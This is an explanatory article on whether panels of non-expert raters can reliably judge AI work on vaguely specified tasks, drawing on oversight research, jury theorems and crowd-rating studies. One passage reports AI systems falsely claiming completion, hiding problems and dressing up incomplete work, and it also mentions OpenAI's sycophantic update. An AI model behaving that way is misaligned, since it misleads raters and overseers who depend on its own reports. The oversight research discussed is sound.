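# Can majorities of non-experts supervise AI work on vaguely specified tasks?

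## What fuzzy tasks are and how lay raters are used to judge them

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge the systems' work, and many of these people have no training in the relevant field. Suppose a bicycle maker asks an AI system for "a useful market report" on electric bikes in Portugal and gets twelve pages with charts and a summary. The company then asks five employees, none of them a market analyst, whether the system succeeded, and four say yes. Those four may have recognised good work, or they may have seen only that the report looked good, and nobody can tell which from the vote count.

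The five employees are lay raters, which means they have no training in the field of the work they judge. Lay raters can be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users of a product. Whether someone is a lay rater depends on the task, so a cardiologist who judges market reports is one.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

You can test a program by running it, but there is no comparable test of whether a market report is useful. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction it takes from a 2024 essay by Jan Leike, who has worked on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic. On a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task lacks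 clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good, as they might when deciding what a research paper implies.

Most real work has both crisp and fuzzy parts. Anyone can check that the percentages in the bicycle report add up to a hundred, but deciding whether it discusses the right competitors takes judgment. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about automated red teaming, in which an AI agent probes another model for bad behaviour. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret what happens and how to present it, even though the job looks crisp.

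A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a bus, though few people could write down the rule they follow. Bowkis and colleagues count this task as fuzzy but easy to supervise, and they put writing in the same group. They call a task hard to supervise when human judgment of it is systematically flawed, which is a stronger condition than raters being unsure. Unsure raters err in both directions, so some of their errors cancel in a vote, but adding raters does not help when they share a mistaken idea of good work, because they all err in the same direction.

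Experts can be systematically wrong too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists could use experiments to correct their error, but the bicycle maker may discover a mistake only after a year of poor sales, or never. The most relevant tasks for lay raters, though, are those that a specialist can judge easily and an outsider cannot, which Bowkis and colleagues call *relative* hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

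The usual reason for asking people to judge such work is that judging is easier than doing. A person can notice that a chair wobbles without being able to build one. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described this idea as the common theme of most proposals for supervising very capable AI. It holds for the market report only as far as the rater knows what to check, since a wrong figure for last year's bike sales looks like a right one. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reported that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its work on human oversight had concentrated on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels (recorded answers to train and test against) did not benefit from reasoning, so the team's techniques did not improve results on them. If so, part of the difficulty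 is finding hard fuzzy tasks that benefit from reasoning and also have labels.

### Missing work, wrong work and the wrong goal

Four employees approved the bicycle report. What might they have overlooked?

How much a rater's lack of expertise matters depends on how the work fails. Part of the work may be missing. For example, the company has five competitors in Portugal and the report gives prices for three. To notice this, a rater needs some idea of what a complete report contains, because nothing in the report shows that a section was left out. Or the work may be wrong, for instance because the market-size figure covers all of Iberia. To catch that, the rater needs knowledge of the subject, or a source to check against and the patience to check. A complete and accurate report may also serve a different goal from the one the company had in mind. Suppose the system wrote for an investor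 who wonders whether the market will grow, but the company wanted to decide whether to open a shop in Porto. An outside market analyst could easily miss that, while the manager who made the request might see it on the first page, even with no training.

Missing work is a common complaint about recent AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, describing his own experience in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), wrote that AIs often stop early and claim to have finished, fail to mention problems, and make sloppy or incomplete work look good, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite a similar finding from OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.5 falsely reported completion in 29% of samples on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Impossible tasks are an extreme test, but such false reports (overclaims) are a particular problem for lay raters,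 who may have little to judge by besides the system's own summary.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured the problem of the wrong goal more directly in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, which studied people who ask an AI in plain language to build software. They describe a *specification gap*, where users leave out requirements they do not know about or have no time to spell out, and a *verification gap*, where the result is too complex for those users to check. The researchers wrote detailed requirements documents based on real websites and treated each as what an imagined user truly wanted. They then gave three AI coding tools only a short opening request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and asked for a full requirements document. As scored by another AI model, the tools' documents met between 46% and 60% of the hidden requirements on average. All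 three tools did worst on user experience design, at 33% to 51%. A rater who saw only the request and the finished document could not have noticed most of this shortfall, because the document could fully and correctly answer the request as worded.

### Where lay judgments enter AI development

AI developers collect lay judgments in several ways, and the oldest in wide use is paid comparison. A worker sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one (a preference vote). The developer trains a second model to predict these votes, then adjusts the AI system towards answers that the second model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In his 2024 talk, Leike gave typical questions for human labellers: which of two responses is better or less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether a long series of actions by an AI agent harmed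 anyone. He said such questions were mostly still easy enough that developers could pay people to answer them, but he expected that to end. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) still called human feedback critical for alignment, but they described checking the facts in AI outputs as already challenging for people.

Public voting sites collect preferences from anyone who wants to vote. On Arena, the best known, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, which the site computes with a statistical model for paired comparisons. Developers also put unreleased models on the site under codenames to see how voters respond, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies. In a 2026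 announcement, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes.

The remaining route is the feedback button, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses of these ratings. The company added them as a reward signal in training an April 2025 update. It also looks at them, together with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, when it tries a candidate model on a small number of users before deciding whether to launch it. For the April update, OpenAI gave users' reactions more weight than the doubts of some expert testers, launched it, and began withdrawing it within days.

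A user who presses a feedback button knows what they wanted but may not know whether the answer is correct, while a paid rater usually judges somebody else's request and has to guess its purpose. A preference vote ranks two outputs without establishing whether either is good enough, so a half-finished report can win against a worse one. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the button does not record what.

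### Sandwiching

To measure how good lay judgments are, a researcher has to know which outputs are faulty, and fuzzy tasks have no answer key. Leike named two ways researchers had dealt with this. They can observe an outcome, for example by running a piece of code, or they can pay people who know more about the task to give better answers than the original raters did. Fuzzy tasks rarely have outcomes to observe, and waiting for one is sometimes unacceptable, for example when an agent's plan could harm people if carried out, so researchers have to rely on the experts.

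The experimental design built on this idea is called sandwiching, because the AI model's ability on the chosen task lies between that of non-experts and experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned it into an experiment at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some of the knowledge or skill needed to do it or check it. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably apply it as people wish. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, without any help from experts, including texts that experts wrote earlier. The experts, who can judge the result properly, then assess how far the non-experts succeeded. In Bowman and colleagues' example, non-clinicians try to get sound medical advice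 from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Expert help is banned because the experiment stands in for a future in which AI systems outperform every available expert.

A study of lay votes needs only part of this apparatus. The researcher shows the same outputs to lay raters and to experts, keeps the two groups apart, and treats the experts' verdict as the standard, or expert reference. (Experts disagree with one another on fuzzy tasks, so the reference is a working standard and should not be mistaken for the truth.)

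Making sure that lay raters are not experts is harder than it sounds. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from specialised exams, and questions about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to read. The time limit kept capable readers from knowing the story well, and answer keys were used in place of live experts. Five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one person in each group from the results for doing far too well without help. The excluded person got 84% correct on the exam questions, against 57% for the other four, and 89% on the story questions, against 49%. The exclusion made sense for their purpose, but an ordinary panel of five would have kept that person, who would have had one vote against four.

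Sandwiching works only while better judges exist, and Leike expects them to run out for the most advanced systems. As a supplement, he suggested having someone insert a flaw into an output and record it, so that the researcher knows the altered version is very probably worse than the original. The weakness, he noted, is that inserted flaws may not resemble the ones AI systems produce by themselves.

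### Sensitivity, specificity and agreement

Once there is a reference, the comparison only requires counting. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 market reports. A panel of lay raters voted on each report, and experts judged the same reports.

| | Experts: faulty | Experts: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay majority rejects | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Lay majority accepts | 12 | 72 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

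*Sensitivity* is the share of faulty cases that the raters detect, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. *Specificity* is the share of faultless cases that they pass, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. This panel rarely objects to good work but misses most bad work. It might also detect some kinds of fault much better than others, which the overall 40% would not show. For example, if ten of the faulty reports contained errors and ten had parts missing, the panel could have caught seven of the reports with errors and one of those with missing parts.

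The panel and the experts agree on 80 reports out of 100, which sounds respectable. But a rater who accepted every report without opening it would agree with the experts just as often, since 80 of the reports are sound. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise by chance if both sides kept their overall rates of rejection and distributed the rejections at random:

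κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The experts reject 20% of the reports and the panel rejects 16%, so *p*ₑ = 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.704, and κ = (0.80 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, which is the score of the rater who accepts everything.

Kappa, however, depends on how common faults are. If the same panel, with the same sensitivity and specificity, judged 1,000 reports of which only 50 were faulty, raw agreement would rise to 87.5% but kappa would fall to about 0.19. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies also give the underlying counts.

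When raters give scores, say from 1 to 10, researchers often compute an intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form, this is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than differences between raters of the same report. If the variance between reports is 3 and the variance among raters of one report is 7, the ICC for a single rater is 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3. Averaging the scores of five independent raters divides the 7 by five, so the ICC of the average is 3 / (3 + 1.4), or about 0.68.

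That increase is the statistical reason to use a panel, but the ICC measures only how consistently the raters score. If all five give higher marks to reports with attractive charts, their shared preference counts as a difference between reports and raises the ICC. Comparing the scores with the expert reference is the only way to detect this error.

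## Which errors a majority vote removes and which it keeps

Suppose each of the five employees has a 60% chance of judging the bicycle report correctly. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong, which happens about 32% of the time if their mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same misleading chart, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong 40% of the time, as often as any one of them alone.

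### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the general case in 1785. An odd number *n* of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right tells you nothing about the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

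P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. As voters are added, the sum approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below it.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
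|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more often you toss it, the more likely it is that most tosses come up correct, even if the bias is slight. If the coin is biased towards error, more tosses make it more likely that most come up wrong.

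A majority vote can therefore judge more reports correctly than a single rater while catching fewer of the faulty ones. Suppose each rater detects 40% of faulty reports and passes 90% of sound ones, and 20 of 100 reports are faulty. A single rater judges 80 of the 100 correctly on average and catches 8 of the faulty ones. A majority of eleven independent raters judges about 85 correctly but catches only about 5 of the faulty ones. The gain comes entirely from passing more of the sound reports. A majority of 101 would pass nearly all the reports, both sound and faulty.

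Condorcet also assumed that all voters are equally competent, but real panels are mixed. If a market analyst who is right 90% of the time joins four colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the five is right about 79% of the time, so the company would do better to ask the analyst alone. Matching her accuracy without her would take about 40 such colleagues voting independently. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes, which may not be true of a vague request.

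Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, their votes are still correlated when they share causes, such as the same evidence, the same way of thinking or a hot room. Even if the five employees never discuss the report, their votes can still be correlated because they all read the same summary.

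### Ratings: shared bias and individual variance

The same problem is easier to see with scores than with votes. Suppose the report deserves a score of θ. Each rater gives θ + *b* + *e*, where *b* is a bias that all the raters share and *e* is the rater's own deviation, which averages zero and has variance σ². If the individual deviations are independent, the expected squared error of the average of *n* scores is

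E[(average − θ)²] = *b*² + σ²/*n*

Every score contains *b*, so only the second term shrinks as the panel grows.

Suppose experts give the report 5 out of 10, lay raters give it 7 on average, and the variance among lay raters is 7, as in the earlier example. The expected squared error of their average score is 4 + 7 = 11 with one rater, 5.4 with five and 4.28 with 25. It never falls below 4, the square of the two-point gap between lay raters and experts. The first four extra raters remove 5.6 points of squared error, and the next twenty remove only 1.1.

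Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, collected estimates that show such a bias. They asked 144 students in Zurich for six figures about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. The median first guess, made before the students saw each other's answers, was too low on all six questions. For the border, the median was 300 kilometres, while the true length is 734. Asking another 144 students from the same university would probably not have changed the median much.

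A bias that raters share does harm when it raises the scores of some reports but not others, as happens when raters reward attractive presentation. If raters instead add two points to every report, the ranking stays the same, and so does the result of a preference vote between two reports.

### How many raters a panel is worth

A bias that affects some reports and not others shows up as correlation, because the raters then tend to go wrong on the same reports. For yes-or-no judgments, you can measure it by giving each rater a 1 for every mistake and a 0 for every correct judgment, and then averaging the correlations between all pairs of raters. Call that average *r*. The variance of the panel's average is then σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n* instead of σ²/*n*. An independent panel with the same variance would have

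*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

members. This is the effective number of raters, a measure that comes from survey sampling. With 25 raters and *r* = 0.2, it is 25/5.8, or about 4.3. With 100 raters it is 4.8, and it can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 5. A company that pays for 100 opinions at this level of correlation gets less than five independent ones.

The formula describes only the variance of an average. It leaves out any bias that is the same for every report, because correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together. A panel can therefore have a high effective number and still be badly wrong. The formula also gives only a rough, and sometimes poor, estimate of how often a majority will be right.

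### When extra raters make the panel worse

Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on 70% of the items, and 35% of the time on the rest, where something misleads them. They vote independently on each item, so the only thing they share is which items mislead them. Applying Condorcet's formula to each group of items gives these results:

| Raters | Clear items (70%) | Misleading items (30%) | All items |
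|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 94% | 24% | 73.0% |
| 9 | 98% | 17% | 73.8% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 6% | 71.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy peaks at nine raters and then falls. Beyond nine, adding raters barely improves the vote on clear items but makes it wrong more often on misleading ones, which smaller panels sometimes get right by chance. Enlarging this panel from nine to 25 would nearly triple the cost and reduce accuracy.

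The effective number of raters doesn't show this. The average correlation between the raters' mistakes is about 0.19 here, so 25 raters count as 4.5 independent ones, and that number keeps rising with every rater added. Yet the panel of 25 does worse than a majority vote of five independent raters who were each right 66.5% of the time, which would reach 79%, and worse than a vote of three, which would reach 74%.

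The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the jury theorem that allows for misleading items. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of items on which the evidence points the right way, plus half the share on which it points neither way. Adding voters never lowers accuracy if, for every margin, competence exceeds one half by that margin at least as often as it falls short by it. The example breaks this condition because raters are 15 points below one half on 30% of the items and never 15 points above it.

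The condition would hold if the misleading items were more misleading. If raters were right only 20% of the time on those items, a single rater would be right 62% of the time overall, and larger panels would get steadily closer to the same 70%. It is the mildly misleading items that make a big panel worse than a small one, because a single rater still has a fair chance of getting them right. People who run panels rarely know what mix of items they have, so they usually cannot calculate the best panel size in advance.

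### Crowds that were confidently wrong

Betting on American football is a good test of whether people share mistakes in this way, because bettors care about the result and every game has one. Bookmakers handicap the stronger team with a point spread. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than seven. In *Intuitive biases in choice versus estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had fans bet more than $20,000 over a season against spreads that put the favourites at a disadvantage. As a crowd, the fans chose favourites more often than underdogs, even when they knew about the disadvantage.

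The bias grew as fans gained experience over the season, perhaps because they credited their intuition when they won and blamed something else when they lost. But when fans estimated the difference in points between the two teams instead of choosing a side of the spread, their predictions were unbiased. They knew as much about football either way, so part of the shared bias came from the question. A panel asked whether a report is good might likewise share a bias that it would not have if asked how many competitors' prices the report gives, although findings about football may not carry over to market research.

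Asking raters how sure they are may not reveal such cases. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) followed an experiment with a perceptual task, which had suggested that two people who talk freely, and so presumably share how confident they are, do better than either alone. Koriat removed the talking. People answered alone (the first study had 40 undergraduates at the University of Haifa), and for each question he took the answer of the more confident member of an imaginary pair. The imaginary pair did better than its better member where most people were right, but worse where most people were wrong.

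Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, explains both results by noting that people are more confident in an answer when more people would give the same one. The common answer is usually correct, so confidence is a useful guide. But on questions that mislead most people, those who answer wrongly are more confident than those who answer correctly. If the bicycle report's market figure looks plausible to nearly everyone, the employee who doubts it will probably be unsure of her own judgment.

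In a British Psychological Society article on the 2012 study, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked whether anyone could tell in advance which problems mislead a crowd. If so, it would be best to follow the least confident person on those problems. Some voting rules are meant to deal with such problems by weighting votes or having raters predict each other's answers, but a plain majority vote doesn't show which problems mislead the crowd.

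### When raters see each other's answers

So far the raters have worked alone. In practice, employees talk, and visitors to a website may see how others have voted. The Zurich experiment tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates. Lorenz and colleagues put the students in groups of twelve and had them answer each question five times. Between rounds, they saw nothing new, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. They earned money for estimates near the truth but nothing for agreeing with each other.

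Seeing other answers made the students' estimates more similar but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The error fell slightly, which the researchers attributed to a quirk of the design. The averages they showed were usually too high, which pulled up students whose typical guess was too low. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range than the middle, so an outsider who used the range of opinion as a guide had to include about one more estimate on each side to capture it. The students also became more confident in their answers.

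Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual students' estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed, but they argued that this was to be expected from the arithmetic. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their mean + variance around their mean

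Suppose the correct score is 5 and three raters give 6, 7 and 8. Their mean is 7, which has a squared error of 4, while their individual squared errors average 4.67. If they compare scores and all settle on 7, the individual average falls to 4, but the squared error of the mean is still 4. Comparing scores therefore makes the raters more accurate on average, but it doesn't help the company collecting the scores, which also loses the disagreement that might have made it cautious.

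Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that people needed to hear reasons, not just numbers. They gave 16 estimation questions to undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. Some students worked alone. Others made a first estimate, discussed it online for 90 seconds in a group of eight to ten, and then made a second. Estimates were significantly more accurate after discussion on 75% of the questions, while those of students working alone improved on none. The median error in groups whose pay depended on the group's accuracy fell from 2,093 feet to 948 feet for the height of the tallest building, but stayed at 23 percentage points for the share of Americans who have a pet.

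These are the errors of individual students, so some of the improvement could be the mere convergence that Rauhut and colleagues described. Convergence is unlikely to explain all of it, because some of the errors fell a long way and the groups were exchanging facts. The study shows that the benefit of sharing information can outweigh the loss of independence, at least for questions on which somebody in the group knows something useful.

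Researchers have since tried to identify when social influence helps. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a simple mathematical model to reproduce an earlier experiment, and concluded that the question of influence's net effect was "ill-defined", because the effect depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested a related idea on data from four experiments with 2,885 participants, and found that the effect depended on whether a few of the first guesses were enormous.

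When a few guesses are far too high, a plain average is a poor guide. The Zurich students' mean guess for the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 was 838, while the median guess was 170 and the true number was 198. Almaatouq and colleagues found that in such cases groups do better if some members have more influence than others, because the influential members are unlikely to be the ones with wild guesses and they pull the group away from those guesses. When the first guesses include no such extremes, unequal influence makes the group less accurate.

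A yes-or-no vote cannot benefit in this way, because a wild opinion still counts for only one vote. But discussion can still spread facts among voters. If one employee has noticed that two competitors are missing from the report, she would lose a secret ballot four to one, but a five-minute conversation might change the result. A confident employee might also persuade the rest that the report is fine, so it seems sensible to hold a vote both before and after the conversation.

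### Human and machine panels

AI developers now often replace human raters with language models, and some take a vote among several models, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A related task was to pick the better of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

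The nine judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes on the three sets of items. On the set where they did worst, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimity was weak evidence that an answer was correct. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

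The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different companies, so using different developers did not ensure different mistakes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The models in this panel date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Using more judges did not help either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on the same three kinds of item and found 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes by the same measure, slightly fewer than Kohli got from nine.

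Choosing the judges well helped a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with models that were individually much less accurate. They could always find a replacement that raised the accuracy of the vote, by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, because the strongest models largely duplicated each other. At most 11% of the 32-judge panel's error was a constant tilt towards particular labels. Nearly all the rest varied from item to item, so a fixed correction could not repair the panel.

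Kohli simulated human panels of ten by drawing labels at random from the 100 on each item. These panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Li and colleagues compared models with people more directly by measuring how well a panel reproduces the whole spread of human answers, including the minority ones. The 32 models did about as well as two to four people picked at random. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar models would do only as well as four people at most.

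The two studies do not show that lay panels are safe from shared errors, because both define the correct answer as the one the human majority gave. An error that most of the 100 people made counts as correct, and only departures from it count as errors. This makes the simulated human panels look as good as they possibly could. The tasks also suit ordinary readers, who need no training to see that one sentence contradicts another. Most of a panel judging a twelve-page market report may lack the same piece of knowledge.

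## Which kinds of quality lay crowds can judge

Most members of a panel are more likely to lack the same piece of knowledge on some tasks than on others. Researchers outside AI have asked ordinary people to rate news stories, surgical operations and mathematics answers, and compared their ratings with those of experts. Some crowds matched the experts, while others could hardly tell a beginner from a veteran. One explanation is that crowds judge well when the item itself contains the evidence of its quality and common knowledge is enough to interpret it. On this view, they judge badly when quality becomes clear only later or takes a specialist to check.

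### Credence goods

Economists classify products in a similar way. You can see the colour of a bicycle before you buy it, and you find out whether the saddle is comfortable by riding it. But if a mechanic replaces the bearings and the bike runs well, you still don't know whether the old bearings would have lasted another five years. Economists call such a repair a *credence good*: the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it and has to trust the seller. Much medical and legal advice is also a credence good.

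The bicycle maker's market report is partly a credence good, because if the new shop fails, the cause might be a bad report, a poor location or a wet summer. A market analyst could check much of the report in an afternoon, so whether it is a credence good can depend on who reads it.

### Language labels

Lay crowds should do best on everyday language, because nearly everyone has the knowledge needed to judge it. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. They chose five tasks that already had expert labels and had ten workers label each item, collecting 21,690 labels for less than $26 in total. The workers rated the emotions in headlines, scored how similar two words were, decided whether one sentence followed from another, said which of two events came first, and picked the right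 meaning of "president" in a paragraph.

A single worker's emotion ratings matched the experts' less closely than another expert's did, but on average four workers together did as well as one expert. Anger took only two workers and surprise took nine, while ten fell slightly short for fear. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority of ten was right 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% of cases in one part of the same collection and 96% in another.

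For the word "president", the majority disagreed with the expert label on only one of 177 examples. In that example, nine of the ten workers correctly said that an Egyptian president was the head of a country, but the expert label described him as running a company.

These results show little about the limits of a crowd's ability, because Snow and colleagues picked tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn, and allowed only multiple-choice answers or numbers within a fixed range.

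### Old news and fresh news

News is harder to judge, because readers can rarely tell from a headline alone whether it is true. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles from a set Facebook had selected, partly because its models predicted that they were misleading. On Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after seeing only the headline and opening lines. Half of them also saw who had published each article. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles online.

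The three fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The researchers compared the fact-checkers' average ratings with those of small lay crowds, balanced between Democrats and Republicans. With eight lay raters who knew the publisher, the correlation was 0.58, which is not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22, it was 0.66. Each rating took about 36 seconds, so ten cost roughly 90 cents.

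The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than the ratings of any one of them. If the three were equally reliable, a correlation of 0.66 with their average would correspond to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. So a crowd of 22 does almost as well as a professional, which is still remarkable for people who had read only a headline and a few lines.

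Lay crowds could presumably tell true news articles from false ones because many false stories look false to anyone who knows roughly how the world works. Allen and colleagues describe most of their headlines as implausible. The crowd also did best where the answer was clearest. When all three fact-checkers agreed about the articles, a crowd of about 26 would rate a true article above one that was not true at least 90% of the time, compared with 74% to 78% when the fact-checkers disagreed.

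*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) gave its crowds harder material. The researchers divided low-quality news sources, the kind that often publish false stories, into left-leaning, right-leaning and those with no clear leaning, and each day they took the most popular new article from each group. About 90 American adults and a group of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of its publication. This produced 12,883 lay judgments of 135 articles. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct.

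*A Modest Ox*, a 2021 Tech Policy Press article, reports that a single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds drawn at random or balanced by ideology stayed below 63% when the researchers combined their answers by simple rules. Crowds made up only of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a single fact-checker on the same articles.

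The explanation seems to fit fresh news well, since much of the evidence about a new story comes out only later. Many of the articles that Allen and colleagues used were months or years old, and the truth about them was well established. But the fact-checkers in the later study also lacked hindsight, and they still beat the crowd by about ten percentage points. Some evidence was therefore available within three days, and the fact-checkers were better at finding or interpreting it.

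The two studies also differ in other ways. Godel and colleagues showed people the whole article, while Allen and colleagues showed only the top of it, and reading more may have made false stories more convincing. The choice of sources probably mattered too, because someone who knows only which newspapers are respectable will do well on a mixture of mainstream and dubious articles, but that knowledge helps little when every article comes from a dubious source. In preliminary work, Godel and colleagues found that people were better at judging news from mainstream outlets. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in results was due to freshness.

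False news also raises a problem that the explanation leaves out, because people write it to look true. In the classic demonstration of crowd wisdom, visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their average guess was nearly perfect. The researchers point out in their Tech Policy Press article that the ox had nothing to gain by hiding its weight. Lay people can use common knowledge to judge the evidence in an item only if nobody has arranged that evidence to mislead them.

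Other research on news is more favourable to crowds. The review *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* reports strong correlations between crowds and fact-checkers across a variety of designs and sets of articles. For his doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023, revised 2025), Soprano collected thousands of judgments from paid non-experts and found that they often agreed with experts. The quality of the judgments depended partly on their timing and on the workers' experience, and it improved over time in longer studies. A strong correlation is compatible with the shortfall that Godel and colleagues found, because a crowd can put articles in roughly the right order and still give the wrong verdict on many of those near the middle.

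### Surgery on video

Surgery gives a cleaner test because researchers have asked lay raters much the same questions about simple exercises and whole operations. In *Crowd-Sourcing Assessment of Technical Skills (C-SATS)*, Chen, White and colleagues compared ratings from ten expert surgeons with ratings from people who knew nothing about surgery. The researchers received 501 responses from Mechanical Turk in five days and 110 from Facebook users in 25 days, while the ten surgeons took 28 days. They concluded that the untrained raters' assessments were equivalent to the surgeons'.

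Later studies confirmed this for basic exercises. For *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills*, Deal, Lendvay and colleagues (2015) filmed seven trainee surgeons as they moved pegs, cut precisely and tied knots with keyhole instruments. Six surgeons and 203 crowd workers rated 21 clips, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.78. The surgeons were not very consistent with each other (their agreement score was 0.55, where 1 is perfect), so their ratings were an unreliable standard for judging the crowd. Lendvay, Comstock and colleagues (2014) reported in a conference abstract with the same main title that the crowd would score a randomly chosen passing performance above a randomly chosen failing one about 97% of the time.

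*Crowdsourcing in health and medical research*, a review, reports that 16 of 17 studies found crowd ratings of surgical skill effective, but it rates the evidence for agreement with experts as low in quality. The company that sold the crowd ratings also sponsored the 2015 study and employed three of its authors. The result is still believable, because people without surgical training can see when a peg drops.

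Real operations involve planning and dealing with complications, which are harder to see. *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 15 surgeons removing a prostate on a robotic simulator. Five were novices at robotic surgery, five were experienced robotic surgeons who had never done this operation, and five did it regularly. The lay raters, 149 volunteers from a Danish patients' association, gave 1,490 ratings of 45 five-minute videos on a standard scale that includes efficiency and control of the robot. Two surgeons who had done the operation more than a hundred times rated the same videos.

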